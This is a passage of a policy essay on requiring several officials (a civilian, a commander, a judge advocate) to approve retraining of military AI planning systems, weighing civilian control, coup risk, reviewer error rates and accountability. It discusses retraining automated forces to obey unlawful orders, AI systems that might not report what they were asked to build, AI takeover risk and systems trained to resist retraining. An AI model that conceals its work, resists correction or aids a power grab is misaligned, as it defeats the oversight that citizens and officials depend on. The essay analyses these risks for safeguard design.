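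It is hard to tell whether that has happened. The department doesn't generally publish its legal reviews, so outsiders can't compare those written before and after February 2025. There is some evidence that lawyers continued to object. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at the command responsible for strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean had thought the strikes could be unlawful, but more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. If the report is right, the lawyer was independent enough to object but had no power to stop the strikes.

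### A veto or binding advice on the law

A full veto would let the lawyer stop a retrained system for any reason, including a belief that avoiding one crime does not justify 74 wrong refusals. Legal training gives no special insight into that tradeoff. But if the lawyer could only give advice, officials could field a new version the day after the lawyer showed that it breaks the law.

The better rule is probably in between. The judge advocate's opinion would bind on questions of law, and only the general counsel could reverse it, in a signed opinion with reasons. On everything else the judge advocate would advise, and any objection would go to the civilian who decides. A compliant general counsel could still approve an unlawful change, but would have to sign the argument for it, and the judge advocate's original opinion would stay on file beside it.

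Under this rule, the lawyer's role would differ across the three changes. In Change A, the lawyer would rarely find a legal bar, and would mostly check that whoever approved the update had seen how often it mistook farms for tanks. In Change B, the lawyer would decide which test orders were manifestly unlawful and could block a version chosen because it would carry them out, but a civilian official would choose among the remaining versions. Change C has the clearest legal answer. The defence secretary's directive binds the field commander, so the lawyer could stop the change unless the secretary had agreed to let commanders depart from the directive.

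People will argue about what counts as a question of law. A lawyer who dislikes a change may present a policy objection as a legal one, and an official who wants the change may insist that everything is policy. Requiring the lawyer to name the rule the retrained system would break should settle many of these arguments. If the lawyer cites no rule, the objection would still go to the civilian official as advice.

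## Whether a military veto protects or weakens civilian control

Joint approval would let a commander block a retrained system simply for being unwise, even if the President or the Secretary of Defense lawfully wants the change. A judge advocate who blocks a system as unlawful, by contrast, has to name the rule it would break. The commander's veto seems to contradict civilian control, the subordination of the armed forces to lawful civilian authority. The argument for the veto is that without it, automated forces might free one leader from every other limit, including elections.

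### The argument for several consents

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. One can build most of the argument for joint approval from their analysis:

1. Human troops can refuse orders, and this limits what any leader can do with them.
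2. Retraining settles in advance what automated forces will refuse.
3. Anyone who can retrain those forces alone therefore has a power that nobody held over human troops.
4. Requiring several people to consent restores a limit.

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might stop cooperating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, describes two ways this restrains a government. Security forces can overthrow a government that does too much harm to them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), Maurer, a law professor and retired Army judge advocate, writes that senior American officers in 2020 resisted the Trump administration's plans to use troops against protesters and for election security.

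But troops are a less reliable limit than these examples suggest. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's research on how military coups succeed. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so a small faction can win by convincing the rest that it has already won, for instance by announcing victory on the radio. Most soldiers may oppose the coup and still do nothing because each thinks the others have accepted it.

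The claim about retraining depends on timing, because a soldier decides whether to obey after seeing the crowd he is supposed to disperse, while the people who train an automated system shape its response months earlier. Davidson thinks current law might allow engineers to program military robots simply to follow the President's instructions. However, training gives less control than this implies, since narrow training can change other behaviour too. A leader who had a system trained to obey him could not be certain how it would act in its first real crisis. No armed force has yet replaced its soldiers with robots, and officers can still decline to carry out the plans that today's planning systems produce.

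A leader who could retrain military AI without anyone else's approval might gain much more reliable obedience to unlawful orders. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 30 human units, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. All 30 would obey only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If the units were machines running copies of one model, successful retraining could raise that figure close to 100%. The human figure is only illustrative, because real units influence one another. Commanders have always shaped their troops through drill and promotion, but that takes years and affects each person differently, while a new version of a model can reach every copy in a day.

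A plotter also would not need to retrain the whole force. Davidson suggests that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. An approver might regard a tendency to stand down in confused situations as cautious, but it could allow a small faction loyal to the plotter to act unopposed.

The hardest claim to defend is that requiring several people's consent restores the old limit, because a leader who once needed thousands of people to cooperate would now need three signatures. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar posted a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader raised the cynical possibility, which he did not endorse, that leaders might use the threat of coups as a reason to install their own allies as supervisors. Another pointed out that a hacker could alter the training code without asking any of the trusted people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar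 concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because leaders may only consider seizing power when they see a clear opportunity.

Other readers worried that preventing human coups might make it more likely that AI systems seize power for themselves, because a successful coup could end the race to build ever more powerful systems. If such an AI takeover would be far worse than a human coup, they argued, preventing coups might do harm. One reply was that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with great power while few people watched them, which would make an AI takeover easier. Joint approval probably reduces both risks somewhat, because it lets more people examine a retrained system before it is used.

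### Why democratic theory denies officers a veto

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has developed the best-known modern account of why officers should not hold this kind of power. *Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2005) treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent. A principal gives an agent a job, but the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the work, as a builder knows more than a homeowner. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises the question as whether the agent is "working" or "shirking". Shirking means doing what the agent prefers instead of what the principal wants. However hard he works, an officer is shirking if he drags out an order or exaggerates the drawbacks of an option he dislikes.

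In Feaver's account, obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish them. In a simplified version, an officer shirks when

g > p · c

where g is what the officer gains by it, p the chance of detection and punishment, and c the cost of the punishment. Civilians raise p by monitoring officers more closely, and raise c by, for example, dismissing the ones they catch. Now suppose an officer has a veto over Change B, which makes a planning system refuse fewer doubtful orders. If he dislikes the President's policy, he can simply withhold his signature. He has broken no rule, so civilians have nothing to detect and no clear ground for punishment. They can only persuade him, replace him or give up.

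Feaver also argues that civilians have "a right to be wrong". An officer may warn that a lawful policy will fail, but must carry it out if civilians insist, because voters can remove the civilians but not the officer. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) treats this as the principal norm for democracies, although he accepts that it strains military professionalism. The Supreme Court took a similar position in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about the President's power to call out the militia. It held that subordinate officers have no right to review his decision and in effect defeat it. The White House memorandum on military AI likewise traces public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process.

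The best reply to Feaver starts from his own theory. A president is also an agent of the voters, who can punish him by voting him out. The right to be wrong makes sense while voters can still remove him. If he uses retrained forces to stop an election or ignore its result, they lose that power. This reply is strong for changes that affect the use of force at home or whose orders a system follows. It gives an officer no reason to veto Change A, which trains a recogniser to identify tanks under tyres, because no plausible version of it would keep a president in office.

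A veto arguably need not usurp civilian authority if Congress creates it. Elected civilians would have chosen to limit their own power, as they do when they require a president to get the Senate's consent for appointments. But the Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief, and his lawyers would probably argue that Congress cannot let a subordinate officer overrule him on how the forces operate. A veto that existed only in departmental policy would be even weaker, because the Secretary could repeal it.

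Even a lawful veto would depend on officers using it well, and their record is mixed. Maurer compares two groups of retired officers who spoke out on politics. In June 2020, 19 commented publicly on the use of troops against protesters, many in defence of constitutional rights. In May 2021, 124 retired generals and admirals alleged fraud in the 2020 election and described the Biden administration's course as a form of tyranny. Both groups said they were being loyal to the Constitution. Officers are also not always more restrained than civilians. In 1932 President Herbert Hoover sent orders that General Douglas MacArthur's troops not cross the river to a camp of protesting veterans in Washington, but the troops crossed and drove the veterans out. Historians disagree about whether MacArthur received the orders before he crossed.

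### Three disputes over a signature

Suppose a president wants Change B for domestic deployments, and the officer whose signature the rule requires refuses to sign. The change would make the planning system decline fewer doubtful orders, such as an order to hold everyone found near a protest. The President has some power to use troops at home, especially under the Insurrection Act, and in 2025 President Trump sent Marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles to support immigration raids.

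The argument about coups gives a veto the most support here, because the President benefits from the extra compliance and the people it might harm are citizens who could vote against him. But the officer's reasons matter. If tests show that the new version also obeys one manifestly unlawful order in 10 instead of one in 100, a lawyer with binding authority on questions of law could already block the new version. If the rate for such orders has not changed, the officer is substituting his own judgement of the doubtful orders for the President's.

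In practice the law may be unclear. Maurer imagines a general who believes that an order will violate citizens' rights, while the Justice and Defense Departments give him conflicting advice. The general is not a lawyer, the order is presumed lawful, and he has no standard method for weighing the risk to civilian control against the risk that the public will stop trusting the military to be non-partisan. A temporary hold makes more sense than a veto here, because it allows time for someone better placed to settle the legal question.

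The veto also differs from a soldier's refusal in ways that support Feaver's position. A general who disobeys an order knows what it is, and he risks a court-martial, which gives him a reason to save defiance for serious cases. An officer who vetoes Change B takes no legal risk and blocks a whole class of future orders before anyone has given one. The veto would not prevent the deployment, since the President can still tell a human staff to write the plans. It would matter much more if few people could still do that work.

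In another dispute, officers want to avoid delays by adopting a version of Change C that makes the planning system follow a military headquarters over the defence secretary's standing directive. The civilian refuses. Feaver would plainly side with the civilian because the officers would be training a machine to disobey, and anyone worried about a military coup would agree. A secretary can already forbid officers to do this, so justifying the refusal requires no new theory. Joint approval would also require officers to ask before installing the new version, so they could not present it as a routine update. For this to work, the rule has to cover every copy of the system, even when an update reaches only a tenth of the fleet.

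These two disputes suggest that three equal vetoes are a mistake. Ordinary civilian control lets civilians veto any change officers want, but letting an officer veto a change civilians want needs a special justification. That justification exists mainly when the change could help someone keep power unlawfully.

Suppose all three approvers agree on an unlawful change, such as training the system to plan attacks on unarmed protesters. Joint approval would not prevent this, and the change would not count as a problem under Feaver's theory, because the officers are doing what their civilian principals want. Engineers might still refuse to do the training, officers might refuse to execute the plans, and a court might intervene if it learned of the change in time. *AI-enabled coups* describes how automation could weaken some of these checks too, because AI systems that replaced the engineers might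 never report what they had been asked to build.

### What a veto preserves

A veto blocks changes, so it protects whatever disposition a system already has. Suppose each approver has an ideal refusal rate for doubtful orders and approves a new version only if its rate is closer to that ideal than the current version's. The commander's ideal is 10%, the civilian's is 20% and the lawyer's is 50%.

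| Present refusal rate (invented figures) | New rates that all three would sign for |
|---|---|
| 60% | Between 40% and 60% |
| 30% | None |
| 5% | Between 5% and 15% |

The approvers and their preferences are the same in every row. If the system's rate starts at 60%, the lawyer can keep it above 40%. If it starts at 5%, the commander can keep it below 15%, even though the elected government's representative wants 20% and the lawyer wants a much higher rate. If it starts at 30%, the lawyer wants it to rise and the other two want it to fall, so it stays at 30%.

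Whether the veto protects citizens therefore depends on who trained the version in use, and when. In the dispute over Change C, an earlier team might have slipped the headquarters' version into a software update before joint approval began. A new secretary who wanted to restore his own authority would need an officer's signature, and the officer could keep the military's advantage by withholding it. A rule meant to protect civilian control would need an exception for this case. The simplest exception is to let the civilian leadership alone restore any earlier version that all three had approved. Somebody would still have to review the version in use when the rule began.

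One LessWrong reader proposed going further by training systems to resist misuse, so that safety would not depend on who held the password. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's discussion also includes an objection to this proposal, which is that a system that resists retraining may permanently keep bad values if its trainers choose them. This would take the veto's bias toward existing dispositions to its extreme, because no approver could change his mind and allow the retraining.

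### The power to dismiss approvers

Suppose a president replaces the table's commander and lawyer with people who share the civilian's preference for 20%. All three will then approve 20% from any starting point, and the vetoes will have no effect. Presidents can do something like this. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, with more than two years of his term left, and Hegseth removed senior judge advocates at about the same time. Replacing an officer in a top post normally requires Senate confirmation, which takes time and attracts attention. But it may not take long if the Senate agrees with the President, and a single dismissal can deter officers who hope for promotion from using their vetoes.

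Protecting the approver's job would make the veto stronger, but it would also remove one of the main punishments that civilians rely on in Feaver's theory. For example, Chile's 1980 constitution, written under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, barred later elected presidents from dismissing the heads of the armed services without the agreement of a council that included those officers. Chile did not restore the president's power to dismiss them until 2005. An American approver with a protected veto over one kind of software would have much less power than a Chilean commander had, but more effective protection would still make the officer less like an agent of the civilians.

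Suppliers face similar pressure. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two presidential advisers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the directive as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum's own wording is less specific. If the firm is right, the directive adds to the pressure that the Anthropic ruling already puts on suppliers, and an officer's veto would protect a more compliant starting version of the AI.

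### How nuclear launch divides authority

American nuclear weapons already operate under a rule that requires more than one person, but that rule does not limit the President, who alone can order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, his advisers may counsel him but must then transmit and carry out his order. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication", a role that does not include a say in the decision.

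The President orders a launch by reading a code from a card he carries. According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, another official, probably the defence secretary, must confirm the President's identity. That official does not judge whether the launch is a good idea. Further down the chain of command, two-person rules prevent anyone from handling or launching a weapon alone. These safeguards stop a rogue officer or an impostor, but they are not designed to stop a reckless president.

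The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons grew partly out of concern for civilian control. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which reserved that decision for the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* describes this as the first codification of sole authority, and finds that the power comes largely from policy tradition, though officials often cite the Constitution. The nuclear rule would therefore not prevent Congress from choosing a different rule for AI.

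The other common defence of sole authority is speed, since an enemy missile may leave only minutes to respond. This defence has limits even for nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out that no rule requires a president to launch because warning systems indicate an incoming attack. The defence is even weaker for Changes B and C, because nobody needs to alter a planning system's loyalties within minutes.

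The comparison supports a modest safeguard for retraining, a rule that no single person should be able to install a new version. Two technicians could each confirm that the version going into the fleet is exactly the one the authorised official approved. That would help against a hacker or a rogue headquarters. It would not stop a president who openly ordered Change B, just as the nuclear rules do not stop a president who openly orders a launch.

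The nuclear case also involves human crews, who might refuse a launch order they knew to be illegal, although nobody can count on it. Retraining an AI system could remove that possibility. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons can leave room for such disobedience. It suggests that perhaps nobody should build a weapon that is too dangerous to allow any.

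### Dissent that reaches the President

Congress has already given officers a way to influence a decision without being able to stop it. Section 151 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), makes the Chairman the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary of Defense. If another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissent from the Chairman's advice, the Chairman must present both at the same time. He must also have procedures to keep the dissent from unduly delaying his advice. Members can instead advise the President directly, after informing the Secretary and the Chairman.

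For Change B, this would send the President an officer's objection alongside the recommendation to approve. The President could still go ahead, so he would keep his right to be wrong, but he could not later claim that the Joint Chiefs had been unanimous. An officer also has less reason to exaggerate an objection that cannot block anything.

The existing law has gaps for this purpose. A combatant commander is not a member of the Joint Chiefs, so the commander who will use the planning system has no right under this section to have a dissent delivered. Judge advocates are not members and have no such right either. The Chairman consults combatant commanders when necessary, but decides how much of the range of military opinion to pass on. The duty to present a dissent also arises only when the Chairman gives advice on the matter, and a retraining that a program office treats as routine might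 never reach him.

The same section allows any member of the Joint Chiefs to make recommendations to Congress about the Department of Defense after informing the Secretary. This gives members a way to reach Congress when a president ignores their advice. They do not have to use it, however, and an officer who does can still lose his job.

### Overriding a veto, and the role of Congress

A veto that the President or the Secretary can override would draw on both arguments. An officer who declined a change would attach reasons, and the change would stop. To override the veto, a named official would sign a written explanation and send it to Congress with the officer's reasons. Civilians would keep the final decision, as Feaver's argument requires, but anyone planning to abuse power would have to create a record that people outside the executive branch would see.

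When Congress is notified matters more than how the explanation is worded. Congress already receives notice of waivers for autonomous weapons within 30 days, but a faction could seize power in much less time than that. Congress should therefore be notified before a new version takes effect if the change affects domestic deployments or whose orders a system follows. An urgent correction to a target recogniser could take effect before Congress is notified, because delay would be more dangerous and the risk to elections is negligible.

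Notifying Congress only of overrides would miss the worst of the three cases, in which all three approvers agree on an unlawful change. Nobody vetoes the change, so there is no override to report. Congress would have to receive notice of every change of that kind, whether or not an approver objected.

Joint approval, as usually framed, includes only one civilian, who comes from the executive branch. But Congress is also a civilian authority, and the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the government and regulation of the armed forces. Congress seems the natural body to ask for approval when the worry is about the President himself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that authority to set limits on national security AI belongs with Congress. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) makes a related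 criticism, that the memorandum prohibits using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance but leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads, with no dedicated oversight. A president can dismiss those officials.

Congress could not simply become a fourth signatory. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one chamber cancel an executive decision without passing a law. A rule that let a committee approve or reject each retraining would probably fail for the same reason. To stop a particular change, Congress would have to pass a law, and if the President vetoed it, two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override. Congress could also refuse to fund the work, but that usually means waiting for the next budget.

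Notice to Congress is more useful when the opposing party controls at least one chamber, because members of the President's party may prefer not to challenge him. Even then, much of the evidence would be classified, and few members have staff who can interpret a model's test results.

Congress would be more useful if it acted before any dispute. It could require by law that a planning system pass a test of whether it refuses manifestly unlawful orders before anyone fields it for domestic use. The law could also bar training any system to follow one person in defiance of a court. Maurer proposes a limited "safe harbor" statute for senior officers who defy certain domestic orders, intended to check the President and guide the officers. A similar protection could cover an officer who withholds approval because the system failed Congress's test. That officer would be enforcing a decision elected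 civilians had already made. An officer who only disliked the President's policy would not be protected, and could record a dissent but not block the change.

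## How many bad changes three approvers would catch

Even approvers with no political stake in a retrained system can miss its faults, and a second or third reviewer may catch what the first missed. The benefit of extra reviewers depends on how often each one catches a harmful change, how often each blocks a sound one, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for officials who approve military software, so the calculations here use invented numbers for illustration.

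### Three independent reviewers

Let dᵢ be the chance that reviewer i notices a harmful change, and fᵢ the chance that the same reviewer wrongly blocks a sound one. Under joint approval, a harmful change passes only if everyone misses it, and a sound change passes only if nobody objects. If the reviewers err independently, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then

P(harmful change passes) = ∏(1 − dᵢ)

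P(sound change is blocked) = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the reviewers. Suppose each reviewer notices half of all harmful changes (d = 0.5) and wrongly blocks a tenth of sound ones (f = 0.1).

| Rule (invented figures) | Harmful changes that pass | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 25% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 12.5% | 27.1% |
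| Three reviewers, any two can approve | 50% | 2.8% |

Each extra reviewer with a veto catches fewer harmful changes than the one before. Suppose engineers propose 100 changes, 10 of them harmful, and each reviewer blocks half of the harmful changes that reach them and a tenth of the sound ones. The first reviewer blocks 5 harmful changes and 9 sound ones, the second blocks 2.5 and 8.1, and the third blocks 1.25 and 7.3. The third therefore blocks about 5.8 sound changes for each harmful one, and is worth having only if a harmful change does more than 5.8 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. Change C, which makes a planning system follow a field commander over the defence secretary, probably meets that condition. Change A may not, because blocking a sound version leaves troops with a recogniser that can't recognise tanks covered with tyres.

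Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed the same trade-off for firms and bureaucracies. In their model, a hierarchy accepts a project only if two reviewers approve it in turn, while a polyarchy accepts it if either reviewer does. If p is the chance that one reviewer accepts a project, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

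A hierarchy and a polyarchy give different results only when the reviewers disagree. With the figures above, two reviewers would disagree about roughly 16 of the 90 sound changes and 5 of the 10 harmful ones. A hierarchy rejects all 21, while a polyarchy accepts them. The hierarchy is better if a harmful change does more than about 3.2 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. Otherwise, the polyarchy is better.

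A theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable components implies that enough unreliable reviewers, arranged in the right way, could form a perfectly reliable panel. Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that the theorem requires an infinite number of components, so it is of limited use to an organisation that has to pay for them.

### When reviewers share evidence or lack expertise

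The three approvers would probably all read the same test report. Suppose the flaw is missing from that report 30% of the time. The harmful change is then certain to pass in those cases and has a 12.5% chance of passing in the others, for a total of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.125, or 38.75%. Adding a fourth approver would lower this to about 34%, and no number of approvers could bring it below 30%. With the same three approvers, a better report that missed the flaw only 10% of the time would lower it to about 21%.

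Test reports can easily fail to show a flaw. A planning system that obeys some manifestly unlawful orders can still pass a short test by chance, and all three approvers would then read the same clean result. If the test images for Change A included no silage heaps, nobody could discover from the report that the recogniser mistakes them for tanks.

Giving each approver a separate test helps even if those tests are no better than a shared one. If each test independently misses the flaw 30% of the time, each approver's chance of noticing it is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and 27.5% of harmful changes pass instead of the 38.75% that pass with a shared test. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about hospital medicines, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, an approver who doesn't compare the shared report with another source hasn't checked it.

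A flaw may also be visible to only one kind of expert. Suppose the lawyer has a 0.5 chance of noticing a legal flaw, and the civilian official and the commander each have a 0.05 chance. About 45% of such flaws then pass (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95), compared with 50% if the lawyer reviews alone. If the other two each still block a tenth of sound changes, they block about 32 sound changes for every legally flawed one they stop.

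The case for several approvers is stronger when nobody knows in advance which kind of flaw a change has. Suppose a third of flaws are legal, a third political and a third operational, and each approver has a 0.5 chance of noticing a flaw in their own field and 0.05 in the others. One approver alone would miss 80% of the flaws, and all three together would miss 45%. Civilian officials, lawyers and commanders know different things, so joint approval could bring this benefit. But all three rely heavily on the same testers to learn whether retraining had side effects, so the shared-report calculation is more realistic for side effects.

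### Why a reviewer with doubts might still sign

Suppose 10 in every 100 changes are harmful, and d and f have their original values. If a reviewer finds what looks like a problem in a change, the chance that the change is harmful is about 36%. A reviewer working alone who thinks a veto is justified whenever this chance exceeds 25% would block the change.

On a panel of three, though, the reviewer's veto matters only if the other two approve. If both judged the change honestly before approving it, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 15%. The reviewer can reasonably conclude that the apparent problem was a false alarm and approve the change. But if all three reason this way, each is relying on approvals that no longer reflect what the others found.

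Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, developed this argument for juries. Conviction corresponds to approval here because both need everyone's vote. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury gets bigger.

Their model predicts individual votes better than group decisions. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six people who voted under majority or unanimity rules, some after a non-binding straw vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, as the model predicted, but the groups' decisions differed from its predictions.

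*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) responds to the theory by considering mistrials and communication between jurors. Both have counterparts in joint approval. Engineers can revise a refused change and submit it again, so a mistaken veto does less harm than a final rejection would, and a reviewer has less reason to suppress a doubt. Reviewers who talk to one another also don't have to guess what the others found.

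If engineers submit the same harmful change three times and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, its chance of passing at least once rises from 12.5% to 33%. The reviewers therefore need to see any earlier objections and what the engineers did about them.

### Whether people check less when others check too

If each reviewer relies on the other two and d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, 51.2% of harmful changes pass (0.8³), slightly more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would let through. The three would also still block 27.1% of sound changes if f stayed at 0.1. But three reviewers would stop more harmful changes than one careful reviewer unless d fell by nearly three fifths.

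Reviewers sometimes notice less because they have chosen a more lenient standard. Sah and Stiglitz found that when reviewers set their own standards, those in a hierarchy are more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because they know someone will recheck the decision, while reviewers in a polyarchy know someone has already screened the project. Leniency also reduces false alarms, which skimming the file does not. If f fell to 0.02 along with the fall in d, the three reviewers would block only 5.9% of sound changes, compared with 10% for the single reviewer.

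Darley and Latané (1968) ran the classic experiment on reduced effort in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until they heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a severe seizure. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of the 26 who believed one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who believed four others were.

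Darley and Latané calculated the victim's chance of getting help with the same formula as the one for independent reviewers. The chance that at least one person had responded by the end of the seizure was about 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra people almost exactly made up for the drop in each person's likelihood of responding. Groups were slower to respond, though. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance from a group of five.

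Later work has made the bystander effect look less general. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. Those bystanders could see one another, unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment.

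The comparison with approvers is also imperfect because an approver who does nothing blocks the change, while a bystander who does nothing leaves the victim without help. For an approver, the failure equivalent to a bystander's inaction would be signing without reading the change.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient, which is closer to what approvers do. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies but insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. A reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, attributes the uncertainty to a lack of good studies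 and still favours double checks when hospitals use them judiciously.

A second check is rarely independent of the first. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Double checks were required for 3,563 doses and nearly always done, but only 1% of these doses got an independent check. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second (priming). The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they were paying more attention, though an observational study can't establish the reason.

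A trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested checks that really were separate. In simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses gave medicines, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs where each nurse checked everything. The last column in this table applies the formula for independent reviewers to the results for nurses checking alone.

| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Expected from two if independent |
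|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The experienced nurses' results were close to what independent checks would produce, while the less experienced nurses gained nothing from a second check. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two, so they seem to have relied on their partners. Some errors may also be hard for everyone to spot, which would lower the results for pairs even if both nurses tried as hard as they would alone.

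A drop in effort of that size would weaken joint approval without making it useless. It would reduce d from 0.5 to about 0.4, so three reviewers would let through about 22% of harmful changes instead of 12.5%.

Pairs sometimes catch more errors than two people checking independently would. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave nurses a simulated patient with sepsis. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that single nurses caught a wrong dose 9% of the time and pairs 33%, while single nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and pairs 100%. Two independent checks at the single-nurse rates would catch about 17% of wrong doses and 79% of wrong vials. Talking the problem through may have helped the pairs, but the trial was small, and two thirds of them still missed the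 wrong dose.

Asking reviewers a more specific question can catch more errors than adding reviewers. ECRI also describes a 2010 simulation in which nurses used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. At those rates, one reviewer with the prompt would miss 20% of errors, while three independent reviewers without it would together miss 61%. An approval form for Change B should therefore ask for the refusal rate on manifestly unlawful orders before and after retraining, instead of asking whether the change is safe.

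### How far this applies to senior officials

None of these studies involved senior officials, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. A nurse checks a label against a prescription in a few minutes, and there is usually a right answer. An under secretary may have weeks and a staff to help, but has to judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable without an equivalent of the prescription to check it against. Officials also sign by name, and the prospect of blame may make them more careful than anonymous students.

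Other differences suggest officials would do worse. They often receive a summary with a recommendation to approve, which strongly primes them to do so. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another systematic review, lists interruptions, high workloads and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses skip checks. An official who has signed 50 harmless updates may have all three problems when reviewing the next one.

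It is also unclear which group of nurses an under secretary most resembles. Senior officials have decades of experience, but few have read many tests of retrained models. A career tester is probably closer to the experienced nurses, and a new appointee to the less experienced ones.

### Getting value from the extra signatures

Extra approvers are most likely to be worth having if they use separate evidence, have different expertise and reach their first judgements in private. For Change B, the lawyer could write one set of test orders, a career tester working for the civilian official could write another, and the commander's staff could try the system during an exercise. If the department can afford only one set of tests, it would probably gain more from a second test team than from a third approver.

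Each approver should write down what they found before learning what the others think. They can then discuss their findings, which keeps the benefit that the nurses may have got from talking. Writing down a first judgement limits priming. It also keeps a record of doubts that an approver later dismisses, so whoever makes the final decision can see when two approvers noticed the same problem and each dismissed it as a false alarm.

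The department could also monitor how often the approvers disagree. With the original figures, three independent reviewers would split over about 32 of every 100 changes. If a real panel almost never splits, its members may be excellent, or they may be copying one another or following orders. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, similarly argues that in courts an honest panel and a captured one look most alike when they are unanimous.

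To find out which it is, the department could occasionally send the approvers a version with a known fault, as in the hospital trials. The share of these versions that each approver catches would be a direct estimate of d, and the share that all three miss would show how independent the approvers are. The testers would have to keep the faulty versions off operational systems in case all three approvers sign.

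## Who answers for a change that three people signed

Suppose Change B took effect six months ago, so the planning system now refuses fewer doubtful orders. A headquarters orders a strike on a building that its database lists as an enemy command post, although a note in the file mentions that families have moved in. The system writes a plan, an operator forwards it, a commander approves it, and the strike kills 30 civilians. People who ask who was responsible could mean any of four things:

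- who caused the deaths, in the sense that they would not have happened without that person's act or omission;
- who had the duty to prevent them;
- who deserves blame, because they knew or should have known better and could have acted differently;
- who is legally liable, meaning that a court or a superior can punish them under an existing rule.

The answers often differ. The engineer who retrained the system helped cause the deaths, but reported the test results honestly and may deserve no blame. A strike can also be unlawful even if no one committed a crime, and the government still owes reparation for it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a serious violation is a war crime only if an individual acts deliberately or recklessly.

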